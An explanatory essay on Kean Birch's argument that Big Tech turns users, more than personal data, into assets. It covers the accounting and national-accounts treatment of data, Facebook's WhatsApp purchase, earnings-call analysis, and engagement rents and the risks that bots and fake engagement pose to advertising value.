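# Kean Birch on personal data as an asset: how Big Tech measures, values and controls it

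## What does Birch mean by calling personal data an asset?

Kean Birch is a social scientist at York University in Toronto who studies how things become assets, which someone controls and values for the income they are expected to bring in. He works in science and technology studies, a field that examines how technology and society shape one another. In his York University staff profile, *Kean Birch*, he says most of his recent empirical research is on the digital economy. His main case is personal data.

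*Data as asset?* (Birch, Cochrane and Ward, 2021) examines the claim, by then close to common sense in business and politics, that personal data is a new class of asset and that control over it explains how a few American firms grew so large. These firms, which Birch calls Big Tech, are Apple, Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet (the parent of Google) and Facebook (now Meta). According to *Big Tech* (Birch and Cochrane, 2021), the five made up about a quarter of the total share value of the S&P 500, an index of large US companies. Apple alone was worth more than the bottom 167 companies in the index combined.

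D.T. Cochrane, who has a background in economics, was a postdoctoral researcher with Birch at the time, and Callum Ward had held a similar post before him. In *Exploring how personal data is accounted for, governed, and valued*, Cochrane recalls that he had planned to travel to Britain or California for interviews. The pandemic prevented this, so he brought his knowledge of corporate financial disclosures to a draft Birch and Ward had already begun.

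### The claim and the data

The phrase "new asset class" comes from *Personal Data* (2011), a report the World Economic Forum wrote with the consultancy Bain & Company. The Forum and Bain predicted that personal data would be the new "oil" of the century and would "emerge as a new asset class touching all aspects of society". Meglena Kuneva, then the European Consumer Commissioner, had already compared personal data to oil in 2009. Their prediction was rather different from what people now take it to mean. The Forum imagined individuals keeping their data in something like a bank account, controlling it much as they control their money, and getting better compensation when they let others use it.

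A decade later, the phrase had become associated with the companies. Birch, Cochrane and Ward open their summary of the article, Duke University's *What Kind of Asset is Our Digital Personal Data?* (2021), with a remark by Tom Wheeler, former chairman of the US Federal Communications Commission. Wheeler attributes the firms' power to the mathematics that turns private information into "their corporate asset".

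What counts as personal data? Birch (2023), in *Personal Data Governance in the Big Tech Era*, a briefing for general readers, distinguishes three types:

- **Identifiable data** includes names, addresses and birthdates. People mostly hand it over knowingly, for instance when they sign up for a credit card.
- **Anonymous data** carries no identity. A website often collects it through cookies, small files that it stores in a visitor's browser, without the visitor realizing.
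- **Pseudonymous data** has a code or alias where the name would be. Firms often get it from data brokers, companies that compile and sell records about people.

Birch counts anonymous records as personal data because Big Tech firms can increasingly connect them to a particular person. The lack of a name therefore protects people only as long as nobody links the records. The World Economic Forum instead sorted personal data by its origin. People volunteer some of it, such as a social network profile, phones record where their owners go, and analysts use other information to infer data that people never provided, such as a credit score.

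### Selling a thing and holding it

A commodity is something that a producer makes for sale. A baker sells a loaf, and has to bake another one to earn again. An asset earns money while its holder keeps it, as a rented house or a licensed patent does. Owners can sell assets too, as Birch and Muniesa (2020), in *Assetization*, readily grant, but the point is "to get a durable economic rent from them". (Fabian Muniesa, a researcher at Mines ParisTech, edited the book with Birch.)

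Commodities and assets also differ in how much control the seller gives up. Birch and Muniesa observe that nobody can tell the buyer of a coat how to wear it, while the seller of copyrighted music or data can keep restricting what the buyer does with the copy. Supply also responds differently to a rise in price. More people bake bread when its price rises, but when a particular plot of land or copyright becomes more expensive, no competitor can lawfully produce another one, so the high price doesn't bring in the new supply that would lower it.

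Then there is the matter of how anyone arrives at a price. Investors value an asset by capitalization: they estimate its future income and convert the estimate into a sum today. Birch and Muniesa trace the idea to the economist Irving Fisher, who set it out in 1906 and 1907. In its simplest form, an asset that pays an income of $I_t$ in year $t$ has the value

$$V = \sum_{t} \frac{I_t}{(1+r)^t}$$

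where $r$ is the discount rate, the yearly return that investors want in exchange for waiting and bearing risk. Suppose an asset will pay 100 dollars a year for ever and investors want 5 percent. It is worth 2,000 dollars. Now suppose they come to believe that the payment will grow by 2 percent a year. The value jumps to about 3,333 dollars, although the asset has not yet earned one extra cent.

This arithmetic explains why Birch is interested in expectations. An asset's value can change a lot when people's expectations about the future change, whether or not those expectations turn out to be right, so the people who control the asset have every reason to try to influence them.

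Accountants use the word "asset" more strictly. In the version that Birch and Muniesa quote, the International Accounting Standards Board defines an asset as a resource that an entity controls as a result of past events and from which it expects future economic benefits. Birch and Muniesa start from that definition but also apply the word to a skill, a bodily function or a personality, which auditors would not accept on a balance sheet. So something can function as an asset for investors without qualifying as one in the accounts.

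### Why someone has to make an asset

Birch and Muniesa answer the question of how things become assets with "They are made so." Somebody has to do legal, technical and financial work to turn a forest, a gene or a list of web searches into an asset, because none of these is an asset by nature. Birch calls this work assetization.

The legal part rests on the state, which enforces property rights and contracts. Contracts can also pull ownership and control apart. Birch and Muniesa give the example of customers: a company can't own them, but it can control access to them, and for that reason it can treat them as an asset. (The example looks minor in the 2020 book. A year later it had become the main finding, when Birch, Cochrane and Ward concluded that Big Tech turns users, more than data, into assets.)

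Technology makes such control enforceable. Birch (2019) opens *Technoscience Rent* with press reports that farmers in the United States were buying black-market software from Ukraine to hack their own tractors. The manufacturers held the copyright in the tractors' software, and their licence agreements forbade farmers to tamper with it, so a farmer could own a tractor but lack the right to repair it.

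The financial part is the capitalization described above, which never really ends. Managers, lawyers, stock analysts and policymakers keep influencing an asset's value after someone first estimates it.

One person's search history is worth very little by itself, as Birch concedes in the 2023 briefing. Before that history can support a firm's share price, the firm has to get the user to agree to its terms, record the searches in a form it can combine with millions of others, keep rivals from doing the same, and persuade investors that income will follow.

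### Rent, from wheat fields to software

"Economic rent" covers more than the monthly payment on a flat. In *Introduction*, the opening article of a journal issue on the subject, Birch and Ward (2023) go back to the economist David Ricardo's 1817 account of farmland. In a simple example, two fields take the same seed and labour. One yields 100 sacks of wheat, and the other, the worst field still worth farming, yields 60. A farmer would pay up to 40 sacks a year to work the better field, and the landlord collects that payment for owning the field, without growing anything. Birch and Ward extend the idea from land to anything a person can own or control. In their account, rent is value that the owner extracts because the thing is scarce or unusually good, and the scarcity or the quality may be artificial.

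Twentieth-century economists mostly narrowed the idea of rent. Gordon Tullock and Anne Krueger wrote about rent-seeking, meaning efforts to profit from government interference in markets, for example by lobbying. They saw rent as a distortion of a market that would otherwise work properly.

Birch did not propose a new theory of value to replace this, but he did change the emphasis. He uses the word "rentiership" to describe rent as something firms actively do, and he contrasts it with entrepreneurship, which earns profit by making and selling new goods and services. Birch and Cochrane write that rents "are necessarily also constructed". The tractor manufacturers, for example, had to write the licence and lock the software before they could collect rent, whereas Ricardo's landlord collected it because he happened to own good soil.

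Birch and Ward report that some contributors to their own journal issue reject the contrast between rentiership and entrepreneurship because it seems to imply that a bad, rent-collecting capitalism has spoiled a good, productive one. Birch and Ward keep the contrast as a "useful stylization", which seems the right weight to give it. Google built a search engine that people wanted to use, and it also collects income from controlling access to those people. It would be hard to say when the first activity gave way to the second.

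### Oil, raw material and asset

In a November 2019 essay for *The Conversation*, which Stuff reprinted, Birch called personal data "nothing like oil". His main reason is reflexivity, the tendency of people to change when they learn what others know or believe about them. Oil stays the same when someone drills for it, but a person who learns that a platform is recording her clicks may start clicking differently, and then the record no longer describes her. Birch reads Facebook's rule that users must go by their everyday names as a response to this problem. The company needs people to stay consistent because it makes money by connecting data to an identifiable person and selling advertisers access to that person.

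The oil metaphor also obscures the fact that firms make data. Oil is underground before anyone looks for it, but in Birch's later view, as summarized in a book review by Muhammad Bilal, data is an artefact of the systems that firms build to collect it. Oil is also the standard example of a commodity, which a driller sells by the barrel and a buyer burns once.

Shoshana Zuboff, who wrote *The Age of Surveillance Capitalism* (2019), offers a more serious rival account. She told the Harvard Gazette that firms claim private human experience as "free raw material" and translate it into data about behaviour. They turn the data into "prediction products", estimates of what people will do now, soon and later, and sell these to business customers. Asked why firms don't just sell the data, she told The Intercept (2019) that they want to keep all of it as their own property and sell what they make from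 it, because without the raw material "they've got nothing".

Birch and Zuboff agree on a good deal. For Birch, treating something as an asset means keeping it and earning from it repeatedly, which is also how Zuboff's firms treat personal data. In the 2023 briefing, Birch credits Zuboff with the argument that personal data is a new asset class. They disagree about what the income depends on. Zuboff argues that firms compete to predict behaviour well and have learned to intervene in it because intervention yields the most predictive data. In the Duke University summary, Birch, Cochrane and Ward argue that firms can turn people into countable "users" with measurable "engagement" whether or not the measurements lead to changed behaviour, such as different spending. If they are right, a firm that predicts poorly may still hold a valuable asset, at least for as long as advertisers and investors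 trust its measurements.

### From data rentiership to *Data Enclaves*

Birch reached this position in stages, and he changed his mind on one important point. In *The problem of innovation in technoscientific capitalism*, Birch, Chiappetta and Artyushina (2020) argued that the pursuit of rents was increasingly driving innovation itself, citing the conversion of personal data into a private asset as evidence. In *On data rentiership in 'Big Tech'*, a short essay announcing the article, Birch contrasts this with the view of the economist Joseph Schumpeter, who thought that new firms would keep destroying old ones, with patents and similar rights as a temporary reward for taking the risk. Birch replies that "constant innovation means permanent monopoly", because a firm that keeps innovating and locks up each new idea never has to give up the reward.

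*Assetization* appeared in the same year and supplied the general theory, along with a chapter on personal data by Thomas Beauvisage and Kevin Mellet.

Birch changed his mind about the ownership of personal data. In the 2019 essay that Stuff reprinted, he wrote that whoever processes personal data "ends up owning it". By June 2021, he and his co-authors were writing in the Duke University summary that Big Tech cannot legally own personal data as an asset. This is a substantial correction, but the doubt that led to it already appears in the 2019 essay, where Birch asks whether the asset is the data "or is it actually us?" The older wording survives in places, such as the 2023 briefing, which still calls personal data a "private asset". That phrase makes most sense as a claim about control and income rather than legal title.

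*Data Enclaves*, Birch's 2023 book, extends the argument from single firms to markets. Bilal summarizes an enclave as a private ecosystem that a Big Tech firm controls and monopolizes. Birch argues that a handful of firms now run pseudo-markets in place of open ones. He calls much of their innovation parasitic because it serves to lock users in and get around regulation.

All of this later argument relies on the 2021 article, in which Birch and colleagues checked the claim that personal data is an asset class against what the firms and their investors do. They asked whether personal data appears in the firms' accounts, who controls it and how, and what investors are pricing when they value a company like Facebook so highly.

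## Why does personal data not show up in the accounts?

If personal data were Big Tech's main asset, a balance sheet, the list of what a company holds and owes on a given day, would be the obvious place to look for it. Birch, Cochrane and Ward started there. They took the 200 largest US corporations from 1950 to 2020 and compared their tangible assets, such as land, buildings and machines, with their intangible ones. In the Duke University summary, they report that tangible assets fell from nearly 60 percent of the total in the early 1980s to under 30 percent. Intangibles rose from under 1 percent to more than 30 percent in 2016, when they overtook tangibles. (Cash, investments, unpaid customer bills and the like make up the rest.)

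They put part of the rise in intangibles' share of assets down to changes in accounting practice, more mergers and a different mix of industries. Big Tech was moving the other way, although it should have been the extreme example if personal data explained a growing part of the rise, as seemed reasonable to assume. In 2019 intangibles were under 10 percent of assets at Amazon and Google and 15 percent at Facebook. All three had more than doubled their tangible share since they first sold shares to the public. Apple had stopped reporting its intangibles in 2018.

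Even the 15 percent of Facebook's assets that is intangible has little to do with data that Facebook collected. Facebook's 2019 results list 18.7 billion dollars of goodwill and 0.9 billion of other intangible assets, out of total assets of 133.4 billion. Goodwill is the part of a takeover price that the buyer can't assign to anything specific in the company it bought. So about 14 of the 15 percentage points come from past takeovers, and other intangible assets make up less than 1 percent of the total.

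### The effect of data centres

The same pattern is stronger in the firms' 2025 accounts. The 2025 percentages below come from the year-end balance sheets of Amazon, Alphabet (2026) and Meta (2026).

| Share of total assets | All intangibles, 2019 | Goodwill, 2025 | Property and equipment, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | under 10% | 2.8% | 43.6% |
| Alphabet (Google) | under 10% | 5.6% | 41.4% |
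| Meta (Facebook) | 15% | 6.7% | 48.2% |

The two intangible columns don't match exactly, because these balance sheets no longer list other intangibles separately. The difference can't be large at Meta, though, since intangibles would still total only 9 percent if all of its "other assets" were intangible.

Meta's goodwill grew from 18.7 billion dollars in 2019 to 24.5 billion in 2025, but its share of total assets halved because Meta's other assets, above all data centres, grew faster. *Meta Platforms, Inc. PP&E Disclosure*, which reproduces filing data on edgar.tools, lists servers and network equipment at 98 billion dollars before depreciation at the end of 2025, up from 68 billion a year earlier, with another 50.5 billion of construction under way. In January 2026 Meta forecast capital spending of 115 to 135 billion dollars for the year.

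Microsoft went the same way. Calcbench's *How AI Spending Is Affecting Balance Sheets* (2025) traces its property and equipment from 74.4 billion dollars in mid-2022 to 205 billion in mid-2025, and attributes the change across the big firms to the race to build AI. (Amazon's figure also includes its warehouses and vehicles.)

Meanwhile, the number of people who use at least one Meta app on a given day rose by 7 percent in 2025, to 3.58 billion. A ratio that falls because a company bought servers is a poor measure of how much it depends on its users or their data.

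### How accountants decide what counts

Data has difficulty meeting the detailed accounting tests for an asset, although it resembles one in some ways. *Data on the Balance Sheet* (2017), a post by the technology analyst firm RedMonk, argues that data looks like an asset because it has no physical form and companies expect to benefit from it later. The International Accounting Standards Board (IASB) sets out the tests in IAS 38, a standard that companies in much of the world follow. Big Tech reports under US rules, known as US GAAP, which come from the Financial Accounting Standards Board (FASB). The two sets of rules differ in places but treat data that a company produces itself in much the same way.

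An intangible asset first has to be identifiable, which means that the company could sell, license or rent it separately from the rest of the business, or that it arises from a contract or another legal right. A customer database can meet this requirement, since firms trade such databases. But if the company has promised its customers never to pass on their details, the database doesn't count as separable from the business.

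The company must also control the data, which means being able to obtain the benefits and keep others from obtaining them. Under IAS 38, customer loyalty usually fails this test, because without legal protection a company can't stop its customers from leaving. Control doesn't require ownership, so a company may control personal data even though, as Birch, Cochrane and Ward point out, Big Tech can't legally own it. A firm that holds the only complete copy of its search logs, under terms that its users accepted, has quite a lot of control, though less where privacy law lets people demand that it delete their records.

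Data that a company generates itself usually fails the last test, which is cost. An asset's future benefits must be probable, and the company must be able to measure what the asset cost. The engineers and servers that answer searches on a search engine also produce its logs, so any cost assigned to the logs would depend on an arbitrary split of salaries and electricity bills. Under IAS 38, companies may not record brands, customer lists and similar items that they generated themselves. They must also treat spending on research as an expense, a cost that reduces this year's profit and creates no asset in the accounts, although they can record later development work as an asset if it meets a list of conditions.

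US GAAP is stricter still. Companies generally expense both research and development, along with the cost of building intangibles that they can't separate from the business. Software is the main exception, but it makes little difference in practice. Alphabet spent $61 billion on research and development in 2025 but reports that the software costs it recorded as assets "were not material".

A purchase changes this because it sets a price. When one company buys another, the buyer has to estimate the fair value of each identifiable thing it acquired, including things the seller was never allowed to record. The rest of the price is goodwill. This unequal treatment is sensibly cautious, because a price that two parties bargained over is harder to invent than a manager's opinion of what the company's own data is worth.

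### What Facebook recorded when it bought WhatsApp

Facebook's purchase of the messaging service WhatsApp in 2014 shows how much the accounting treatment matters. WhatsApp had revenue of 10.2 million dollars in 2013 and lost 138.1 million, according to Institutional Investor's *Deals of the Year 2014*, which took the figures from a Facebook filing. Facebook (2014) announced the deal in February 2014, offering 4 billion dollars in cash, 12 billion in shares and 3 billion in restricted stock for WhatsApp's employees.

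Facebook's share price then rose, and the press reported a final price of 21.9 billion dollars. The price for accounting purposes was lower, about 17.2 billion, mostly because stock that employees earn only by staying at the company counts as pay. According to Facebook's annual report for 2014, WhatsApp's founders alone received 37.5 million share units on those terms, to be earned over four years.

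Facebook then divided up the 17.2 billion. It identified assets worth about 2.8 billion dollars, which included roughly 2 billion for "acquired users", 450 million for the WhatsApp name and 290 million for the technology. It also took on liabilities of about 0.9 billion. The rest became goodwill (in billions of dollars):

$$17.2 - (2.8 - 0.9) = 15.3$$

WhatsApp's users became a 2-billion-dollar asset when Facebook bought the company. They hadn't been an asset in WhatsApp's own books, and Facebook's much larger body of existing users still wasn't one in Facebook's. Seven years before Birch and his co-authors concluded that Big Tech turns users into assets, Facebook's accountants had put a value on "users" and had no line for "data". This is only limited support for that conclusion, since accountants also record customer relationships when a buyer takes over an industrial supplier. And nearly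 nine tenths of the price went into goodwill, where nobody can tell how much was for users, data, expected growth or the removal of a potential rival.

The value recorded for users also doesn't keep up with the actual user base, because a company writes off an intangible asset with a limited life year by year, however well the business is doing. Facebook's intangible assets other than goodwill fell from $1,294 million to $894 million during 2019.

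### What the low share does show

Because Facebook gathered its user data itself, its 2019 balance sheet would have shown nothing for that data whether it was worthless or worth 500 billion dollars. The low share of intangible assets is therefore no evidence that personal data matters little to these firms.

The rise among the top 200 isn't good evidence about data either. Since 2001, US rules have required buyers to record goodwill in every takeover, and listed companies keep it on their books until it loses value. A large intangible share therefore mainly shows that a company has bought other companies. Calcbench's charts show Microsoft's goodwill jumping at the end of 2023, after it bought the games company Activision Blizzard.

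The figures show that Amazon, Google and Facebook built most of what they have instead of buying it. They also show that the firms own an enormous amount of buildings and equipment, so Big Tech doesn't run on data alone. But Birch, Cochrane and Ward write that they "cannot identify where 'data assets' sit in accounting terms", so they went on to study what the firms tell investors in their earnings calls.

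Takeovers offer a better test, because the rules then require the buyer to look for the missing assets. John Kepler, Charles McClure and Christopher Stewart examined nearly 21,000 deals from 2002 to 2024, worth about 15 trillion dollars. Chicago Booth Review's *Nvidia's Most Valuable Asset Is Not on Its Balance Sheet* (2026) reports that customer data made up about 23 percent of the assets acquired, or more than 1.1 trillion dollars. That figure probably includes more than data, because buyers usually record customer information together with customer contracts and relationships. Most of the sellers were also ordinary companies, not ones like Google. Still, these assets were a large share of what buyers acquired, and they had been largely absent from the accounts before the sale.

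Stock market values point to a much bigger gap. *The Value of Corporate Intangible Assets Worldwide*, from the UN's intellectual property agency, WIPO, estimates that intangibles account for 91.8 percent of the enterprise value of the top 15 US firms. That figure includes chip designs, software and all other intangibles as well as data, so it doesn't show how much of the value comes from data.

### Letting firms record their data

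China has tried to bring data into the accounts with 2023 rules that let a company record it either as an intangible asset or as inventory, the category for goods awaiting sale. This choice resembles Birch's distinction between an asset and a commodity. Disclosure Hub's *Recognizing data on corporate balance sheets* quotes three conditions from a Fortune article by Shivaram Rajgopal, an accounting professor: the data must be identifiable, the economic benefits must be highly probable and attributable to the firm, and the firm must be able to measure reliably what the data cost to generate or acquire.

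These tests closely resemble those in IAS 38. Barely 2 percent of listed Chinese companies have put data on their balance sheets, according to research by Hai Lu and colleagues that Rajgopal cites. One reason is that firms have to value the data at cost, which may be far below what it would sell for. Another is uncertainty over whether the data belongs to the company or the customer. Rajgopal adds that auditors will object to anything that makes their work harder to verify. He thinks companies could fix the valuation problem by recording the cost on the balance sheet and disclosing an estimate of fair value in the notes. He calls the question of ownership "tricky", and here the Chinese experience supports Birch, because a change in accounting rules didn't settle who has the right to the data.

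Standard-setters elsewhere are well behind China. As of February 2026, the IASB was still exploring what investors want to know about intangibles and whether to update the definition, using newer types of intangible as test cases. According to Disclosure Hub, it hadn't yet decided on the project's direction. In the United States, the FASB asked the public in 2024 whether companies should recognize intangibles on their balance sheets, but in June 2026 Chicago Booth Review still described them as typically left off. The FASB did change its rules in September 2025 for software that companies build for their own use, and Alphabet has to apply the change from 2028. But the change concerns the cost of writing code, so it won't bring Google's search records onto the balance sheet.

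### The asset boundary in national accounts

Countries also keep accounts, with their own definition of an asset. The UN's System of National Accounts (SNA), the manual that statistical offices follow when they calculate gross domestic product (GDP), defines an asset as something that a unit, such as a household or a company, owns and derives economic benefits from over a period of time. Anything that meets this definition is inside the "asset boundary".

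The position of the boundary affects GDP. Suppose a retailer pays its staff 10 million dollars to build up customer records that it will use for years. If the records are outside the boundary, the wages are just part of the cost of selling goods, but if the records are inside it, they count as 10 million dollars of investment, and GDP is 10 million dollars higher for the same work.

Birch (2023), in *Assetization as a mode of techno-economic governance*, argues that moving the boundary of what counts as an asset is itself a way of governing. He compares knowledge, education and personal data. Statisticians have redefined knowledge as an asset, which they call "intellectual property products". They treat education as a quasi-asset, because people speak of "human capital" but it stays outside the boundary. Personal data was still under debate when he wrote. In each case, he argues, the accounting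 treatment changes how societies govern what is being classified, often in problematic ways.

Part of this is easy to accept, because governments do use GDP to guide policy, and spending is easier to defend when it counts as investment rather than consumption. The stronger claim, that a statistical convention can alter who has rights over data, needs more evidence, because the SNA gives nobody legal title. It distinguishes the legal owner from the economic owner, the party that takes the risks and is entitled to the benefits, so statisticians can assign data to a company without deciding whether the company legally owns it. This is convenient for them and fits Birch's view that control and income matter more than title, but it also means the accounts can recognize a company's claim to the data before any legislature has voted on it.

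The 2025 revision of the SNA formally ended the debate about data by making it a produced asset in its own right. The 2008 edition had counted the cost of putting information into a database but not the cost of producing the information. The United Nations' *Recording of data in the National Accounts*, the guidance behind the change, defines data as information content produced by "accessing and observing phenomena" and then recording, organizing and storing the results in digital form. The information must also bring an economic benefit when used in production.

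In this scheme, the statisticians separate the phenomenon from the data. They treat a person's click as an event that no company produced and give it no value, but they count the record of the click as a product. Birch also regards data as something firms make rather than find.

Most data never goes on sale. *Valuing data as an asset*, a paper from Australia's statistical office, says data barely appears in business accounts because its use is "to a large extent unpriced". The 2025 SNA therefore generally values data by adding up the costs of producing it: the wages of the people who plan the collection and organize the records, the equipment they use and a share of overheads. As with other fixed assets, only data that a producer uses for more than a year counts as investment. A purchase history that improves recommendations for years would count, but a location record that a firm uses once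 to place an advertisement wouldn't.

The method is practical, but it gives two firms that spend the same amount on data staff the same value of data, even if one collects records on a billion people and the other on a thousand. It doesn't count what users hand over in exchange for a free service. *Making Digital Data Count*, a 2026 conference paper by Bauer and Sorgner on how experts negotiated the revision, describes arguments over how to separate data from research spending and long-lived data from short-lived data. One practitioner asked whether cat videos should contribute to GDP. Bauer and Sorgner expect the revision to raise measured GDP most in countries with large digital sectors, which would make those countries look even further ahead of the rest.

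### Working backwards from forecasts

Some economists think they can value data without adding up what it cost. *The Missing Value of Data*, by Bhutani, Ordoñez and Veldkamp, starts from two omissions in national accounts: investment in data, and the barter in which people exchange information about themselves for a service.

Bhutani and colleagues infer how much data a firm has from how well it forecasts its own revenue. More relevant observations reduce the variance of a forecast's errors. In the simplest case, where observations are independent, of equal quality and the only information firms have, a firm whose errors have a quarter of another's variance must have four times as many observations. The researchers derive from their model how fast data loses its usefulness, then capitalize its value as they would for a physical asset. In their abstract, which The Living Library reproduces,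 they estimate the aggregate value of data at about 1.5 percent of GDP.

This avoids the problem that stopped the accountants, since nobody has to say what a search log cost. But Sargent and Denniston (2023) found "no consensus" on how to value data in *Valuing Data*, their review of the subject, and the 1.5 percent figure rests on the assumption that data is valuable because it improves forecasts. Zuboff would probably accept that assumption, given her emphasis on prediction, but Birch has more reason to object. A platform that a billion people find hard to leave can charge advertisers for access to them even if it forecasts its revenue no better than a smaller rival, and a measure based on forecasts would miss that part of its value.

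## What do Big Tech firms and their investors value instead?

Every quarter, the executives of a listed company present its latest results on a conference call and answer questions from analysts, who advise investors on what the shares are worth. Birch, Cochrane and Ward reasoned that if personal data was a major asset missing from the balance sheet, analysts would use these earnings calls to ask executives how the firm managed the data and what it might earn from it.

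Analysts hardly ever asked the five firms about personal data on their quarterly calls. Birch and his co-authors ran a quantitative text analysis of ten years of these calls. In the Duke University summary, they report that the phrase "personal data" came up less than a handful of times, although five firms reporting every quarter hold nearly 200 calls in that time. Cochrane describes the firms' other disclosures to investors as "nearly devoid" of the subject too.

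Analysts did ask about "monetization", or how a firm would make money from something, usually "users". Speakers on the calls described these users as part of an "ecosystem", meaning the devices, platforms, developers, contracts and standards that one firm ties together and controls. Birch and Cochrane drew on nine years of calls for their companion article and found the word at all five firms. Google led in using it, Amazon used it less, and by 2020 Apple used it most. On Facebook's call for the last quarter of 2020, executives named Apple as one of Facebook's biggest competitors because Apple's messaging service, iMessage, was "a key linchpin of their ecosystem". Birch and Cochrane see this as more than a contest between two messaging apps, since each app brings people into a system where its owner can earn from them in other ways.

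### From person to asset

Birch, Cochrane and Ward describe four steps by which a firm turns its users into an asset.

A firm starts by measuring people. This requires deciding what counts as a "monthly active user" or a "viewable impression" (an advertisement that a person had a chance to see) and building the cookies and Like buttons that record it.

The firm then places its users in an ecosystem, so that what they do in one part is useful in another. When Birch and Cochrane wrote, new users of Facebook's Oculus virtual-reality headsets needed a Facebook account, which let Facebook add headset data to what it already held about them.

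The next step is enclosure, which makes up for the firm's lack of legal ownership. Users sign away rights over their data indefinitely, under terms that the firm can change at will. They can also sign away the rights of friends and relatives by giving an app permission to see other people's details. The firm also uses technical restrictions to make it hard for rivals' products to work with its own.

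Finally, investors capitalize the income they expect, which depends on how the firm makes its money:

- **Apple** locks people in. Birch and Cochrane note that using Spotify on Apple's devices is deliberately more arduous than using Apple Music.
- **Microsoft** sells subscriptions, such as the yearly fee for its office software.
- **Facebook** sells advertisers access to its users, as Google does.
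- **Amazon** collects fees from those who use its platform, including the merchants who sell there.

These are simplifications, because Apple also sells subscriptions and Amazon has a large advertising business. But all four methods bring in money repeatedly from the same people, which in Birch's scheme separates an asset from a commodity.

### Techcraft

Birch and his co-authors call this work "techcraft", by analogy with statecraft. They took the idea from James C. Scott, a political scientist who argued in *Seeing Like a State* that governments have to make a population legible before they can tax or conscript it. Going by nicknames and measuring land by the days it takes to plough may suit villagers well, but a tax collector from the capital can't easily use such names and measures. So states imposed permanent surnames, standard measures and land registers.

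Facebook's rule that people must use their everyday names serves much the same purpose as a compulsory surname. But while a land register served the officials who compiled it, user metrics must also make sense to investors, who never see the underlying records and need a number they can compare from one quarter to the next.

Scott also warned about what measurement leaves out, and his best-known example shows that a metric can omit a great deal and still be profitable for years. German foresters counted only timber and replaced mixed woodland with rows of a single species. They did very well until the later plantings sickened, because the foresters had cleared away things that the trees needed and nobody had measured. Birch, Cochrane and Ward make a similar point about what metrics leave out when they write that "people are not 'users'".

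### Rent from the enclave and rent from engagement

In their companion article, Birch and Cochrane sort the income firms get from this control into several kinds of rent. "Enclave rents" come from controlling an ecosystem: its products, the data people generate by using them, the rules for users and developers, and the enforcement of its technical standards. A firm can charge outsiders for access to the data, keep users in through contracts and incompatible technology, and steer them towards its own products. On the last point, they cite the 2020 US congressional investigation, which concluded that Apple used its control of the App Store to exclude rivals and favour its own offerings.

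"Engagement rents" come from differences among users. Birch and Cochrane apply Ricardo's account of farmland to people. Just as farmers will pay more rent for better land, advertisers will pay more to reach some people than others, and the firm that controls access collects the difference. The most valuable user is one who engages "regularly, unconsciously, and predictably".

Birch and Cochrane use the mobile game *Candy Crush* as an example. Media researcher David Nieborg showed how developers of such games standardize players through metrics like the cost of acquiring one, and called the result "player commodities". Birch and Cochrane prefer "player assets", because a player keeps producing revenue and firms can buy and sell access to the same player repeatedly. The players most inclined to pay for extras are worth the most, and developers can use Facebook's advertising tools to look for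 more of them.

Engagement rents depend more on personal data than enclave rents do. A firm can lock people in without knowing much about them, but it needs records of what each person does to rank them by how much they are likely to spend.

### What a user is worth

An invented company shows how user metrics turn into a market value. It has 100 million users and expects a profit of $25 from each over the next year. Investors want a return of 10 percent and expect the total profit to grow by 2 percent a year for ever. If $N$ is the number of users, $p$ the yearly profit per user, $r$ the discount rate and $g$ the growth rate, the company is worth

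$$V = \frac{N \times p}{r - g} = \frac{100 \text{ million} \times 25}{0.10 - 0.02} = 31.25 \text{ billion dollars}$$

The $25 is plausible. In 2025 Meta made an operating profit of $102.5 billion on its apps, or about $29 for each of its 3.58 billion daily users.

Now suppose that 20 percent of the users turn out to be bots, programs that imitate people, and advertisers stop paying for them. The company has 80 million users left and is worth $25 billion. If the discovery also persuades investors that profits will never grow, $g$ falls to zero and the company loses another $5 billion in value, leaving it worth $20 billion, even though it has lost no more users.

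The size of the first drop depends on how much advertisers had been paying for bots by mistake. If they had always judged their advertisements by the sales that followed, they would already have been paying less, because bots buy nothing. The company would have been earning $31.25 from each of 80 million people, and correcting the count would not change its profit or its value.

### Fake engagement and the "subprime" warning

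Birch, Cochrane and Ward think that such mistakes are a serious threat to Big Tech. Since engagement counts whether or not it changes anybody's behaviour, anyone who can simulate it can distort the value of the asset. They predict that bots and click farms "can and will significantly undermine trust" in it over time. (A click farm is a business that hires people to click on links and like posts.)

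Some of the distortion may come from the firms themselves. Birch and Cochrane point to allegations that Facebook overstated to advertisers how many people their campaigns could reach, and how many watched its videos. In the 2023 briefing, Birch adds an estimate that bots account for close to half of all online activity. This sounds worse than it is, because a lot of bot activity, such as search engines indexing web pages, isn't something advertisers pay for. Birch also mentions Oobah Butler, a British journalist who got a fake London restaurant to the top of TripAdvisor's rankings.

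The broader argument comes from Tim Hwang, a former Google employee, in his 2020 book *Subprime Attention Crisis*. The title compares online advertising to the risky mortgages behind the 2008 financial crisis. Hwang calls what the platforms sell "attention assets". In Birch's summary, Hwang argues that nobody can see clearly what advertising space is worth or whether the advertisements work, and that a few intermediaries such as Google and Facebook distort the market. He also argues that people increasingly ignore advertisements, with fewer than 1 in 100 clicking on one they see. Hwang suspects that advertisers are overpaying for something that hardly works, whereas Zuboff fears that the firms predict and steer behaviour too well.

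Birch wrote in 2023 that the value of online advertising was falling and "could crater at some point in the near future", but so far it has done neither. Meta's advertising revenue rose by 22 percent in 2025 to $196.2 billion, and Meta (2026) reported another $114.4 billion for the first half of 2026, up 30 percent. Veiga (2026) reported in *Meta Q3 revenue tops estimates* that the company's total revenue, nearly all of it from advertising, grew by 26 percent in the third quarter.

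Google's growth is slower and less even. Alphabet (2025) reported double-digit growth in both search and YouTube advertising for the third quarter of 2025. A year later, search revenue was up 12 percent (Xinhua, *Alphabet reports rising Q3 revenue, falling net income*, 2026), but YouTube's advertising growth had slipped to 9 percent (Cobb, *YouTube Ad Revenue Jumps 9% in Third Quarter*, 2026). *Google ad clicks gain 8% in Q3* (Rijo, 2026) gives the volumes and prices behind Google's figures, taken from Alphabet's quarterly filing.

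| Change on a year earlier | Volume | Price | Revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta, 2025 | ads shown, +12% | per ad, +9% | +22% |
| Meta, second quarter of 2026 | ads shown, +14% | per ad, +12% | +27% |
| Google search and other, third quarter of 2026 | paid clicks, +8% | per click, +4% | +12% |
| Google partner sites, third quarter of 2026 | ads shown, −14% | per ad shown, +14% | about −2% (calculated) |

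Advertisers were paying more for each advertisement and each click, which suggests they were not losing faith in what they were buying. Volume fell sharply for the advertising that Google places on other companies' websites and apps, though Rijo reports that the app business was growing while the website business shrank. That looks more like a shift in where people spend their time than a collapse of trust.

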